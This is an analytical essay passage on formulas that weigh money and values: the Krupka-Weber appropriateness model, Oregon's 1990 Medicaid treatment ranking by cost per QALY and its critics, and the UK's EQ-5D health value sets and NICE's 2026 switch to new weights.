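Here πᵢ(a) is the money that person i receives from action a, and vᵢ is the value she places on it. N(a) is how appropriate her society considers the action, and γᵢ is how much she cares about social appropriateness. To estimate N, Krupka and Weber asked people to rate each action on a four-point scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate, and paid them if they matched the most common answer. This gave people a reason to report what others think, even if they disagreed with it.

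Krupka and Weber tested the idea with the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with a stranger. In the standard version, the decider started with $10 and could give some away. In the "bully" version, each person started with $5, and the decider could give or take money. In either version, the decider could keep all $10 or split it equally, so a function of the final amounts alone predicts the same choices. People were more generous in the bully version. They also rated taking from the stranger as much less appropriate than failing to give.

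An invented example shows how the formula explains the difference. Suppose each dollar is worth 1, an equal split has an appropriateness of 1, and keeping everything has an appropriateness of –1 in the standard version and –1.5 in the bully version. Compared with an equal split, keeping everything brings an extra $5 but loses 2γ in the standard version and 2.5γ in the bully version. A person therefore splits the money if γ is above 2.5 in the standard version or above 2 in the bully version. Someone with a γ of 2.2 keeps all $10 when she starts with it, but won't take the stranger's $5.

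Investigators estimate the weights by regression, which finds the weights that best predict the choices from the money and the appropriateness ratings. Capraro and Perc note that this yields average weights, so a moderate γ could describe a population of moderates or a mixture of highly moral people and selfish ones. The scale is again a problem, because someone has to turn four verbal categories into numbers before multiplying them by γ. The formula also treats the effects of money and morality as additive. Testing that assumption would require something like Anderson's design, with several sums of money crossed with several levels of appropriateness.

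Capraro and Perc prefer to replace N(a) with each person's own opinion of how right the action is. They cite an experiment in which advice about what others approve of made participants more generous only when their choices were public, which suggests that social approval matters less when nobody is watching. In another study, asking people what they personally considered morally right increased donations to real charities by 44%. This is good evidence that thinking about morality can change behaviour outside the laboratory, although some donors may have wanted to act consistently with their answer.

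## Oregon's 1990 ranking of medical treatments

The formulas in Anderson's experiments described judgements about imaginary cases and were not used to make real decisions. In 1989 Oregon began work on a formula that would help decide which treatments were covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for poor people. Medicaid is funded by the federal and state governments and has to follow federal rules. Bodenheimer (1997), in *The Oregon Health Plan*, traces the project to Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia who needed a bone marrow transplant in 1987. The legislature had stopped paying for transplants earlier that year, and he died amid heavy publicity.

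John Kitzhaber, an emergency physician who was president of the state senate, thought that a legislature short of money could remove people from Medicaid, pay doctors less or cover fewer treatments. He preferred to cover fewer treatments, provided that the state dropped the least valuable ones. The savings would help Medicaid cover everyone below the federal poverty line. A 1989 law therefore created a Health Services Commission of five physicians, a public health nurse, a social worker and four consumers to rank health services from most to least important. The legislature would then decide how far down the list to fund services, but could not change the order.

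### Whose judgements went into the formula

The commissioners ranked condition-treatment pairs, such as appendicitis and appendectomy (removal of the appendix). For each pair, they needed to know what happens to patients with and without the treatment, how good or bad those outcomes are, and what the treatment costs. According to the Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991), the commissioners found too few conclusive studies of outcomes, so they asked Oregon's doctors to estimate the probability of each outcome five years after the condition began.

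The commissioners obtained the values through a telephone survey, using an adapted version of the Quality of Well-Being Scale, on which people rate 25 symptoms and three kinds of impaired functioning. *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, by DiPrete and Coffman, reports 1,001 respondents. The commission used their average ratings as weights. It also held 12 public hearings, and volunteers ran about 50 community meetings. The commissioners had hoped to collect ratings at the meetings too, but the organisers thought two hours was only long enough to look for consensus. The meetings therefore produced general statements about what people valued, which the original formula could not incorporate.

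DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan for the state, write that these methods captured the priorities of the people the insurance would cover. But Bodenheimer reports that two thirds of the people at the meetings were health care providers and only 5% were on Medicaid, which suggests otherwise. A 1992 evaluation by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, found that over a third of the survey responses were inconsistent. Terdal (2024) reproduces this part of the evaluation in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*.

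### The quality-adjusted life year

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a number for the quality of health during it. Full health counts as 1 and death as 0. Baker (1999) reports in *Cost-Effectiveness Articles* that Oregon counted a year with "pain, stiffness, weakness, numbness, or other discomfort" as 0.747, so four such years were worth about three healthy ones. People rated conditions in Oregon's survey, whereas in other surveys they say how many years of life they would trade for better health.

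Treatments have uncertain results, so the formula uses expected quality, which is the quality of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. Suppose a patient has the discomfort just described, and a treatment gives her a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of no change. Her expected quality is 0.747 without treatment and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.747 ≈ 0.975 with it, a gain of about 0.228. Oregon then calculated

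cost per QALY = cost of treatment / (gain in quality × years the gain lasts).

If the treatment costs $1,000 and its effect lasts ten years, its cost per QALY is about $439. The commissioners put the treatments with the lowest cost per QALY at the top.

The reason for this order is that, if the state pays for treatments from the top until the money runs out, it buys as many QALYs as the budget allows. This reasoning assumes that a QALY is equally valuable whoever receives it, and that a hundred people gaining a hundredth of a QALY each is as good as one person gaining a whole one. Quality must also be measured on an interval scale, because the formula treats a rise from 0.9 to 1 as equal to a rise from 0.1 to 0.2.

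### A tooth and an appendix

The state released the list in May 1990. In a 1991 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, the physician David Hadorn made the best-known comparison, between appendectomies and capping a tooth whose soft inner pulp is exposed or nearly so.

| Treatment | Cost | Gain in quality | Years | QALYs | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | $38 | 0.08 | 4 | 0.32 | $119 |
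| Appendectomy | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | 46.56 | $123 |

Baker gives $122 for the appendectomy, a difference small enough to come from rounding. With either figure, the tooth treatment ranks above an operation that saves people from a fatal infection. DiPrete and Coffman recall a similar problem with crooked teeth caused by thumb-sucking, and say the results conflicted with every commissioner's judgement. The commission never sent this list to the legislature.

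David Eddy, a physician who specialised in cost-effectiveness, replied that the critics were forgetting about cost. For the price of one appendectomy, Oregon could buy about 151 tooth caps, which yield about 48 QALYs, slightly more than the appendectomy's 47. Baker reports Eddy's own version, which compares 105 tooth caps with one operation for ectopic pregnancy, a dangerous pregnancy outside the womb. The formula doesn't imply that one tooth matters more than one life. And because tooth caps and appendectomies cost nearly the same per QALY, Oregon would have paid for both or neither under almost any budget.

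This corrects a common misreading, but many people would still save one patient from dying rather than treat 151 teeth, and would do the same if the number were 1,000. But under Oregon's formula, treating enough teeth always outweighs saving a life.

### The rule of rescue and the quality of the data

Hadorn thought the formula omitted the rule of rescue, the duty people feel to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger, even when the money would do more good elsewhere. The rule fits the public reaction to Coby Howard well. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Oregon’s New Medical Plan Seeks to Ration Treatment*, the legislature had cut transplants for a handful of patients in favour of prenatal care for more than 1,200 pregnant women, none of whom was publicly known.

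The rule fits the tooth and appendix example less well, because nobody on the list is identifiable. Each line covers any patient with that condition. If people still object to the order, they seem to be giving priority to preventing death, whether or not they can name the person who would die. A formula could include that priority as an extra weight on life-saving treatments, but identifiability isn't an attribute of a treatment.

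Eddy put more of the blame on execution. *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter replying to his article, lists the causes he gave: errors in the cost data, vague definitions of health states, omitted values such as the rule of rescue, and misapplication of the method. Eddy accepted part of Hadorn's point by including the rule of rescue among the omitted values. He suggested that people benefit from knowing that others will be rescued, and that this benefit could be measured by surveys and added to the formula.

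A small error in estimating a treatment's benefit can greatly change its rank when the benefit is itself small. *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) cites a study in which people rated life with a harmless, pea-sized cyst on the hand at 92 on a scale from 0, as bad as death, to 100. This rating implies that the cyst is 8% as bad as death, which is hard to believe. The implied loss of 0.08 equals the estimated gain from capping a tooth. If the true gain from the cap were 0.008, its cost per QALY would be about $1,190 and it would rank far below the appendectomy. An error of the same size in the appendectomy's gain of 0.97 would hardly change its cost per QALY.

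But better technique wouldn't always have helped. Baker notes that Oregon didn't discount future benefits, though economists commonly do. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the appendectomy would cost roughly $330 per QALY and treating the tooth about $134, because most of the years an appendectomy saves are far in the future.

In *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996) compared four versions of the list with cost-effectiveness estimates from economic studies and with Oregon's own data. They used rank correlations, which are 1 if two orders match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and –1 if one reverses the other.

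| List | Correlation with published estimates | Correlation with Oregon's own data |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | –0.08 | +0.99 |
| 1991 | +0.39 | +0.06 |
| 1992 | +0.25 | –0.05 |
| 1993 | +0.24 | –0.03 |

The correlation of 0.99 shows that the commission applied its formula faithfully in 1990, but the correlation of –0.08 shows that the resulting list bore almost no relation to what economists had found. This is good evidence for Eddy's view, because people who reject a list built on bad data haven't necessarily rejected cost-effectiveness. The 1991 list came closer to the published estimates even though the commissioners had stopped ranking by cost per QALY, perhaps because they used common sense to correct some of the errors. A correlation of 0.39 is still low enough that the list could reflect a priority on saving lives, but the gap could also come from more errors, including errors in the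 published estimates.

### Why the rejection doesn't locate the fault

The tooth's position followed from the formula, the survey weights, the doctors' estimates, the costs and the durations together. The commissioners judged the position wrong, which implies only that at least one of these assumptions was false or that the commissioners were mistaken. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the same difficulty in physics in 1906, arguing that an experiment never tests a single hypothesis in isolation.

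Very different corrections can therefore put the appendectomy first. One is to cut the gain from treating the tooth to 0.008. Another is to leave the data unchanged but count every QALY from a life-saving treatment three times, which lowers the appendectomy's ratio to about $41. The commissioners' reaction to this pair of treatments can't show which correction is right. To find out, an investigator has to hold some of the assumptions fixed while varying others.

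Baron and Ubel came close to doing this. They asked volunteers on the internet to rate the benefit of 16 treatments, gave them the costs, and ranked the treatments using each person's own ratings, so errors in doctors' estimates could not explain any objections. In the version closest to Oregon's method, the computer divided each person's benefit ratings by cost. People still wanted to revise the resulting list, and they tended to move expensive treatments up. The average correlation between a treatment's cost and the wish to move it up was 0.40. In another version, people instead said how many lives saved would be as attractive as treating 100 patients, a question meant to capture priorities for public spending. The correlation was then 0.43. Improving the survey questions, as Eddy proposed, might therefore not have saved the list.

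Baron and Ubel attribute these revisions to the prominence effect, in which people choosing between options concentrate on the attribute that seems most important. In an earlier experiment, people usually preferred a road safety programme that saved 100 lives for $55 million to one that saved 30 for $12 million. But when asked how many lives the expensive programme would have to save to be equally attractive, they usually said more than 100. Baron and Ubel infer that people looking at a ranking neglect cost. They advise officials to repeat a doubtful procedure more carefully instead of moving items by intuition.

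The inference is plausible, but another of their results suggests that people may simply have disagreed with using value for money as the basis for the list. When people rated treatments with the costs in view, a tenfold increase in cost lowered the rating by only about 2.5 points out of 100, whereas dividing by cost, as Oregon's formula did, would have cut the score by 90%. They gave cost far less weight than the formula did, even before they saw a ranking. The volunteers were also unrepresentative, and their answers had no real consequences.

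### Categories and moves by hand

The commissioners sorted the pairs into 17 categories rather than try to isolate the fault, and they ranked the categories with the public meetings in mind. Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery from an acute condition came first, maternity care second, and treatments that prevent death without full recovery third. Treatments that bring little or no improvement came last. Within each category, the commissioners ranked pairs by gain in quality, without dividing by cost. The result was close to a lexical rule that ranks pairs first by category and then by benefit.

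It is hard to tell how closely this order followed the public's values. Ian Timm, whose organisation ran the community meetings, told the Los Angeles Times that Oregonians had "valued quality of life more than length of life". Yet three of the top five categories concerned fatal conditions. Sorting also required judgement. A recurrent illness could count as acute or chronic, and the choice could change its rank substantially.

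The commissioners then went through the list line by line and moved pairs by hand. Staff thought about a quarter had moved, but the Office of Technology Assessment found that 53% had moved at least 25 lines and 24% at least 100. The final list had 709 lines, and the legislature agreed to fund the first 587. By moving pairs by hand, the commissioners brought 30 into the funded group and took another 30 out of it. Some oddities remained, such as conditions for which surgery ranked above the drugs that doctors would normally try first.

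### The disability objection

Oregon needed federal permission to change its Medicaid programme. On 3 August 1992 Louis Sullivan, the US Secretary of Health and Human Services, refused it on the grounds that the ranking conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act. His department argued that the ranking was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than a non-disabled person's.

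The department objected partly to whose judgements the state had collected. It cited research showing that people without a disability underestimate the quality of life of those who have it. In Oregon's own survey, people who had experienced a problem also rated it as less severe than others did. The weights also affected the ranking. When Oregon's analysts replaced all of them with 0.5, more than 120 services moved at least 30 places, and one moved 161.

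Better weights would not answer the deeper objection, because the same number has to measure both how much it matters to keep a disabled person alive and how much it matters to relieve the disability. Suppose a treatment costs $10,000 per person and saves two people for 20 years each. One returns to full health, while the other uses a wheelchair and has a quality weight of 0.7. The treatment costs $500 per QALY for the first and about $714 for the second. If disabled people themselves put the weight at 0.95, the second figure falls to about $526. But a treatment that restores the ability to walk for 20 years then gains only 1 QALY instead of 6, so it drops down the list.

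Oregon ranked treatments, not people, so a wheelchair user with appendicitis had the same claim to an operation as anyone else. That makes the example less damaging to Oregon than to a system that calculates QALYs for each patient. But the problem remains for treatments that typically leave survivors disabled. The 17 categories had the same problem, because they ranked saving a life with full recovery above saving one without it. The department also objected to the commissioners' use of "quality of life" and "ability to function" in ranking the categories. It noted, too, that the plan covered liver transplants for other kinds of cirrhosis but not for cirrhosis caused by alcohol, apparently without medical grounds.

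Bodenheimer calls the grounds for refusal "somewhat questionable" and reports that some people in Oregon suspected President Bush was afraid of being seen to ration care before the election. The commission had to remove the survey data and made a new list, which Tengs and colleagues describe as based mainly on five-year survival and human judgement. The Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993, and the plan began in February 1994.

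According to Bodenheimer, 85% of the items ranked almost the same as before. DiPrete and Coffman say that the commissioners' own judgement reintroduced values from the survey and the meetings, so the similar rankings may not mean that the survey had never mattered much. If they are right, the federal refusal removed the weights from the calculation but not necessarily their influence on the result, and it made any remaining bias harder to find.

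### Adjusting the list until it looks right

Changing a formula after it gives an unacceptable answer can be a reasonable way to learn. A commissioner who moves appendectomies up the list may discover that she gives extra weight to preventing death. She can then add that weight to the formula and apply the revised formula to every treatment. If the results are acceptable, and the formula also places new treatments where careful judges would put them, the change has improved the formula and the new treatments have helped to validate it.

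If commissioners move treatments up or down a list one at a time, they can eventually make any list match their judgements, whatever formula it started from, so the match is no evidence for the formula. By 1991 the ranking was almost unrelated to Oregon's own cost-effectiveness data, and the commissioners had in effect abandoned the original value function. They may have been right to abandon it, but their list was closer to a table of expert judgements than to a calculation from public values.

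A later revision looks more like learning. In 2006 the commission adopted a new formula:

score = category weight × sum of impact scores × effectiveness × need for treatment.

The impact scores cover factors such as healthy years lost, suffering and effects on other people, and cost is used only to break ties. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization methodology* states that the commission adjusted fewer than 5% of lines by hand, compared with over 70% under the previous method. This fit is much better, but the commissioners chose the weights and decided which results needed correcting, so it mainly shows that the formula reproduces their views.

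The new weights are also hard to reconcile with a public demand for rescue. Maternity care has a weight of 100 and prevention 95, while treating fatal conditions has 40. If two treatments are fully effective (a score of 5) and always needed, a preventive one with a total impact of 7 scores 95 × 7 × 5 = 3,325, which is more than the 40 × 15 × 5 = 3,000 for a life-saving one with a total impact of 15. There was little evidence of support for this change. The Oregon Health Services Commission's *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List* reports a survey of more than 200 doctors, hospitals and other stakeholders. Only 31 replied, and 30 of them approved of the new emphasis on prevention. DiPrete and Coffman expected the set of unfunded treatments to stay virtually the same, so the change in order may have had little effect on patients.

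Public acceptance is weak evidence for similar reasons, since people can be content with the system without agreeing with the ranking. DiPrete and Coffman claim that providers and patients have never questioned the list's integrity, but disability advocates have, and as late as 2024 Terdal was supporting a state bill to ban the use of QALYs in it. Bodenheimer found that complaints were rare by 1997, but also that most treatments below the funding line did little good, that some doctors chose a diagnosis above the line to get a patient treated, and that 87% of enrollees belonged to health plans that were free to ignore the list. One plan paid $75,000 for a nine-year-old's chemotherapy and bone marrow transplant, which was below the line.

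When the legislature decided in 1991 to fund treatments only through number 587 on the list, state senators voted against applying the same limit to their own health insurance. Kitzhaber claimed only that the plan was better than the existing system, which left hundreds of thousands of people uninsured. That is a strong argument for the policy, whether or not the list accurately reflects what Oregonians value.

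## How the United Kingdom values states of health

Oregon's commission had to remove its survey weights from the calculation after the federal refusal of 1992. The United Kingdom has relied on similar weights for more than two decades. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses treatments for the National Health Service (NHS), mainly by comparing a new treatment's extra cost with the extra quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) it provides. NICE (2026) announced in April that its committees would use a higher threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, following a government decision.

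The weights therefore affect whose treatment the NHS pays for. Suppose a medicine costs £12,000 more than the existing treatment and adds 0.4 QALYs. That is £30,000 per QALY, which is within the range. If the public considered the same improvement less important, so that it added only 0.3 QALYs, the cost would be £40,000 per QALY. NICE might then reject the medicine unless the manufacturer cut the price.

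### Five attributes of health

NICE prefers to measure adults' quality of life with a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers five attributes: mobility, self-care (such as washing and dressing), usual activities (such as work or housework), pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. According to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), the original version, the EQ-5D-3L, dates from 1990 and has three possible answers for each attribute: no problems, some problems or extreme problems. The newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, was released in 2009 and has five: no, slight, moderate, severe or extreme problems.

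The answers form a five-digit profile. ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) explains that in the newer version, 11111 means no problems and 55555 is the worst possible state. With five attributes, three levels give 3⁵ = 243 states, and five levels give 5⁵ = 3,125.

The extra levels let people report mild problems that they otherwise don't report. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) found in *EQ-5D population norms for England* that 59.6% of adults in a 2014 national survey reported no problems on the three-level version, compared with 44.6% of a different sample who completed the five-level version in 2017. Neither version has questions about hearing, sight or tiredness, so problems with these count only if they affect one of the five attributes.

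Patients describe their health on the questionnaire, and a value set converts each profile into a number on the scale that Oregon used, where death is 0 and full health is 1. The value set is a table of weights estimated from interviews with the general public, so the weights reflect the public's judgment of how bad each state is, rather than the patients'.

### Trading years of life

The weights come from time trade-off interviews. *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers*, a British study of a rare skin disease, describes the usual procedure:

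1. The interviewer describes a state of health and asks the respondent to imagine living in it for ten years and then dying.
2. The interviewer offers a shorter life of t years in full health instead.
3. The interviewer raises or lowers t until the respondent finds the two lives equally good.
4. The value of the state is t/10.

If she thinks seven healthy years are as good as ten years in the state, the state's value, v, is 0.7. This assumes that the value of a life is its length multiplied by its quality, so that 10v = 7 × 1.

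Some respondents would rather die at once than spend ten years in a very bad state. For them, the current form of the interview, composite time trade-off, adds ten years of full health before the ten bad years. The respondent compares these twenty years with t years of full health. If she is indifferent when t is 6, then 10 + 10v = 6, where v is the value of the state, so v is –0.4. If she would give up all ten healthy years to avoid the state, v is –1, the lowest value possible in this interview.

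For states worse than death, British researchers in the 1990s instead asked how many years of full health would have to follow the bad state to make the whole ten-year life no worse than immediate death. Someone who wanted eight healthy years after two bad ones implied that 2v + 8 = 0, so v = –4. With quarter-year steps, values could go as low as –39. The researchers therefore rescaled the negative values to lie between 0 and –1, which turned –4 into –0.8. Cheng and colleagues note that using different procedures for states better and worse than death raised doubts about whether their values were comparable. After the rescaling, a step of 0.1 below zero no longer represented the same trade as a step of 0.1 above it.

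A respondent's answer also depends on things other than her view of the illness. A mother who wants to see her children grow up may refuse to give up any years, which gives even a painful state a value of 1. Someone who cares little about the distant future may willingly give up several years, because they come at the end of her life. The interview records both attitudes as judgements about health.

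### The formula from the 1990s

Interviewers can't ask about every state, so researchers fit a formula to the states they do ask about. The economist Paul Dolan published the formula for the three-level questionnaire in 1997. It starts from 1 and makes these deductions:

| Attribute | Some problems | Extreme problems |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.069 | 0.314 |
| Self-care | 0.104 | 0.214 |
| Usual activities | 0.036 | 0.094 |
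| Pain or discomfort | 0.123 | 0.386 |
| Anxiety or depression | 0.071 | 0.236 |

It also deducts 0.081 once if the person has any problem at all, and 0.269 once if any attribute is at the extreme level. The worst state therefore scores

1 – 0.081 – 0.314 – 0.214 – 0.094 – 0.386 – 0.236 – 0.269 = –0.594.

On this scale, a year in the worst state cancels out about seven months of full health.

The deduction of 0.269, known as the N3 term, is an interaction, because the effect of an extreme problem depends on whether the person already has another one. A person with some problems in her usual activities scores 0.883. Extreme anxiety lowers her score by 0.505, to 0.378. If she already has extreme pain, the same anxiety lowers it by only 0.236, from 0.228 to –0.008. The deduction of 0.081 is a smaller interaction of the same kind.

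An order-preserving transformation could remove the interaction from these four scores, as it did for Ben's ratings of the rescues. But NICE multiplies the scores by years of life, so such a transformation could still change which treatments the NHS buys.

Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026) point out in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* that the N3 term applies to 211 of the 243 states, and that 210 of those score below 0.5. The exception is the state of a person who can't perform her usual activities but has no other problem, which scores 0.556.

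### The value set that NICE rejected

The five-level questionnaire needed its own value set. *Valuing Health-Related Quality of Life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2016) reports interviews with 996 adults in England, who each valued ten states by time trade-off and made seven choices between pairs of states. The final value set, published in 2018, gave the worst state –0.285, much closer to the value of death, 0, than Dolan's –0.594.

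The Department of Health and Social Care commissioned an independent review. As Cheng and colleagues summarise it, the reviewers' main concerns were how the researchers had conducted some interviews and how they had treated logically inconsistent answers. Answers are inconsistent if, for example, someone gives severe pain a higher value than slight pain with all else equal. The reviewers also questioned whether the statistical assumptions justified extending the results from the few states in the interviews to all 3,125.

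Four other experts raised concerns, and NICE decided in 2019 not to use the value set. It noted that the English study was one of the first of its kind and that researchers had since improved the international procedure and its quality checks. NICE's *Expert advice on EQ-5D-5L* records that Devlin and her co-authors disagreed with the review and published a defence of their methods. Researchers still dispute the findings, and many continue to use the 2018 values.

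Nobody can settle the dispute by comparing the 2018 values with the true ones, because there is no independent measurement of how bad a state of health is. Reviewers can only check whether the interviewers followed the procedure, whether the answers make sense and whether the statistical model suits them. Failing these checks is a good reason to distrust a value set, but passing them doesn't prove that it is right.

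In the meantime, NICE's *Position statement* told companies to convert answers from the new questionnaire to the old value set. The current conversion uses answers from about 50,000 people who completed both questionnaires. It predicts how someone with a given five-level profile would have answered the three-level version, then applies Dolan's weights for "some" and "extreme" problems, even when patients reported slight or severe ones.

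### The 2023 interviews

For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues interviewed 1,200 adults in England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland between January and September 2023. They conducted 1,102 of the interviews by video and 98 in person. Each respondent valued ten states by time trade-off. The interviews covered 102 states, with an average of about 118 valuations per state before exclusions. The values of the other 3,023 states come from the formula.

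Rowen and colleagues fitted a random-effects Tobit model. Tobit models are designed for measurements with a cut-off. The lowest value a respondent can give in the interview is –1, even if she considers a state far worse than death, so the model can treat an answer of –1 as "–1 or lower". The random effects allow for some people giving higher values than others to every state.

The worst state scores –0.567, close to Dolan's figure. Usual activities and anxiety or depression have more relative weight than in the old value set. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics (OHE), adds that mobility and self-care have less relative weight, and that pain or discomfort remains the greatest concern. OHE is a research organisation that the pharmaceutical industry's trade association founded in 1962.

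The new formula also appears to be additive. Cheng and colleagues divided the difference between the 2018 and 2026 scores into a separate contribution from each attribute, which they couldn't have done exactly if either formula had contained a term like N3. An additive formula is easier to explain, but the interviews covered only about 3% of the states, so most of the scores depend on the assumption that one problem doesn't change how bad another is.

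Rowen and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't account for all the characteristics of the data at once. The research foundation that owns the questionnaire funded the study and had representatives on the steering group, as did NICE and the government. An independent team checked the data at five stages and tested whether the modelling could be reproduced. The study was therefore much better protected against errors than the 2018 study, although the team checked only for departures from the method and did not assess whether time trade-off is the right method.

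The two five-level value sets give similar scores for most people. When Cheng and colleagues applied both to the same 7,169 adults, the average scores were 0.885 with the 2018 values and 0.891 with the new ones. Among people who described their health as very bad, the averages differed more, at 0.313 and 0.243, largely because of pain, so the choice of set matters most for the sickest patients. The comparison can't show which set is more accurate, because they came from studies with different populations, questions and models.

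### NICE's decision

NICE opened a public consultation on 15 April 2026. It was due to close on 13 May, according to the original announcement, but ran until 27 May, according to a later progress report. In a written question that month, a member of Parliament asked what adoption would mean for medicines that improve quality of life without prolonging it, especially those that help people to work. In *Medical Treatments*, the health minister, Ahmed (2026), replied that NICE was planning the change and had opened a consultation.

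NICE announced its decision on 27 August 2026. According to Cheng and colleagues, an interim methods statement overrode the existing manuals and made the five-level questionnaire and the new value set standard for all adult assessments from that day. NICE had proposed to apply the change only to assessments that started afterwards, and not to reopen old decisions just because the weights had changed. Decisions that affect two patients with similar needs may therefore use different sets of public values, one from the 1990s and the other from 2023.

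### Which treatments gain and lose

Before the decision, Biz and colleagues repeated the calculations for 39 past NICE decisions, replacing the old scores with new ones. The table gives the median changes.

| Type of medicine | Decisions | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer medicines | 17 | +13.7% | –12.0% |
| Other medicines that extend life | 11 | +9.6% | –8.8% |
| Other medicines that don't extend life | 11 | –37.0% | +58.8% |

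All 17 cancer medicines became better value for money. All 11 medicines in the last row became worse value; these included treatments for migraine, ulcerative colitis, sleep apnoea, psoriasis and alopecia. Among the other life-extending medicines, seven became better value and four became worse value.

This happens because most patients score higher under the new value set and their scores are closer together, even though the worst states score about the same. Suppose an illness scores 0.5 under the old value set and 0.65 under the new one. One treatment gives patients two more years in that state, so its benefit rises from 1 QALY to 1.3. Another treatment relieves the illness for ten years without prolonging life, raising the score from 0.5 to 0.7 under the old set and from 0.65 to 0.78 under the new one. Its benefit falls from 2 QALYs to 1.3. The second treatment is therefore twice as beneficial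 as the first under the old set, but only equally beneficial under the new one.

NICE warns that the 59% increase comes from only 11 decisions and may not apply to all treatments that improve quality of life. Most of the medicines in this group also produced very small gains in QALYs, so a modest price cut could greatly reduce the cost per QALY. NICE does not expect a significant loss of access. It may well be right, but it bases this on confidential prices that outsiders can't check.

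The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry, which represents manufacturers, is less optimistic. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026) reports that the association examined 71 assessments and found that patients could lose access to some medicines or face new restrictions. Manufacturers benefit from higher prices, so they have a reason to emphasise the losses, but the association and NICE both found that the same kinds of treatment do worse.

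The higher threshold offsets part of the change. A medicine that cost £20,000 per QALY under the old value set would cost about £31,800 after a 59% increase, still within the new range. One that cost £25,000 would cost about £39,800 and exceed it. Marshall (2026) reports in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* that the same trade association found in November that the threshold had improved access to new medicines. The higher threshold would have had that benefit under the old value set too, so it doesn't show that the new weights are harmless.

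NICE also identified groups that could be worse off, including people with multiple sclerosis, Duchenne muscular dystrophy and ulcerative colitis, whose conditions can count as disabilities in law. People with cancer, which also counts as a disability, are likely to benefit. NICE plans to train its committees to recognise these effects and to accept other measures when there is evidence that the EQ-5D is unsuitable. This could help individual treatments, but the committees would still have to decide when to depart from the formula.

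### Public and patient values

NICE requires the values to come from a representative sample of the public. A good argument for this is that taxpayers fund the NHS, everyone may need it, and people who don't yet know which illness they will have are less likely to favour treatments for a particular disease.

But most members of the public have to imagine the states they value. A person asked to imagine using a wheelchair may think about the day she can no longer walk rather than the years of adapting that follow. US officials made a similar objection to Oregon's survey. On the other hand, a patient who reports that she is content may have lowered her expectations because she sees no chance of improvement. It would be unfair to treat her resignation as evidence that she needs little help.

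The national survey data can't show how far the public and patients differ. Cheng and colleagues found that, after adjusting for age, income-related deprivation and other characteristics, people with a limiting long-term illness scored 0.255 lower under the public's new weights and rated their own health 19.8 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100. These two differences can't be compared directly, because 0 means being dead on the public's scale but the worst imaginable health on the patients' scale. So although 0.255 is more than 0.198 (the patients' difference rescaled to run from 0 to 1), this doesn't show that the public exaggerates the effect of illness.

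Using patients' values wouldn't necessarily help patients, because a higher value for living with a condition leaves less to gain from relieving it, as in Oregon. The switch to the new value set had much the same effect. For example, NICE may now assign a higher value to living with multiple sclerosis and a lower value to relieving it.

### How measured values age

The interviews behind Dolan's formula took place in 1993, and NICE used his weights until August 2026. A respondent who was 18 in 1993 would have been about 51 by then, and many of the older respondents must have died. In *Better data for better decisions*, an article for NICE, Cooper argues that the old data no longer reflect how people think about health, because the population, medicine and public awareness of health have changed.

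This is plausible, especially for mental health, which people discuss much more openly than they did in 1993. But the new weights are weaker evidence of changed values than they seem. The old questionnaire described the worst level of mobility as being confined to bed, and the new one describes it as being unable to walk about. Many people would consider being confined to bed worse, so mobility could get a lower weight even if nobody's values had changed. OHE also cautions that differences in the questionnaires and interview methods may explain part of the shift.

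A better test would ask a new sample the old questions, because keeping the same questionnaire removes one of the alternative explanations. NICE cites research from other countries in which values changed substantially over time, including a Dutch study that produced new values for the same three-level questionnaire after 20 years. This evidence supports updating the weights regularly, but it doesn't show how much of the British change came from changes in people's values.

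NICE's claim that the new set gives a "more accurate" picture of what matters to people needs a similar qualification. The newer data and better checks are sound reasons to prefer the new set. But part of the fall in the estimated benefit of a migraine treatment may come from dropping the N3 term or changing the questions about states worse than death, both technical choices that the people interviewed didn't make.

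### Discarded answers

Rowen and colleagues let respondents review their answers and mark any they would reconsider, then excluded those answers. This makes sense if a value judgement is supposed to express what someone thinks after reflection. A respondent who misunderstood the task, or who noticed that she had valued a severe state above a mild one, would not want her mistake to affect NHS decisions.

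However, the exclusions also affect whose judgements count. People who find it hard to imagine trading years of life may be more likely to doubt their answers, and they may also value health differently from those who find the task easy. The sample matched the UK population by age, sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic group, but the answers left after the exclusions may not represent that population's values. Investigators could check this by estimating the formula with and without the excluded answers. If the weights barely changed, the exclusions would be harmless. If they changed a lot, investigators would have to choose between the two formulas by deciding whether a person's first answers should represent her, or only the answers she stands by.

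### From one's own health to other people's

The interview asks each respondent about her own life, while NICE must choose between the lives of different people. Suppose a respondent would accept eight healthy years instead of ten with chronic pain, so a year with the pain has a value of 0.8. NICE then treats relieving five people of this pain for a year as equal to giving one person an extra year in full health, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. She might reject that exchange, because she would give up two years of her own life for her own benefit, whereas the NHS would be withholding a year of life from someone else.

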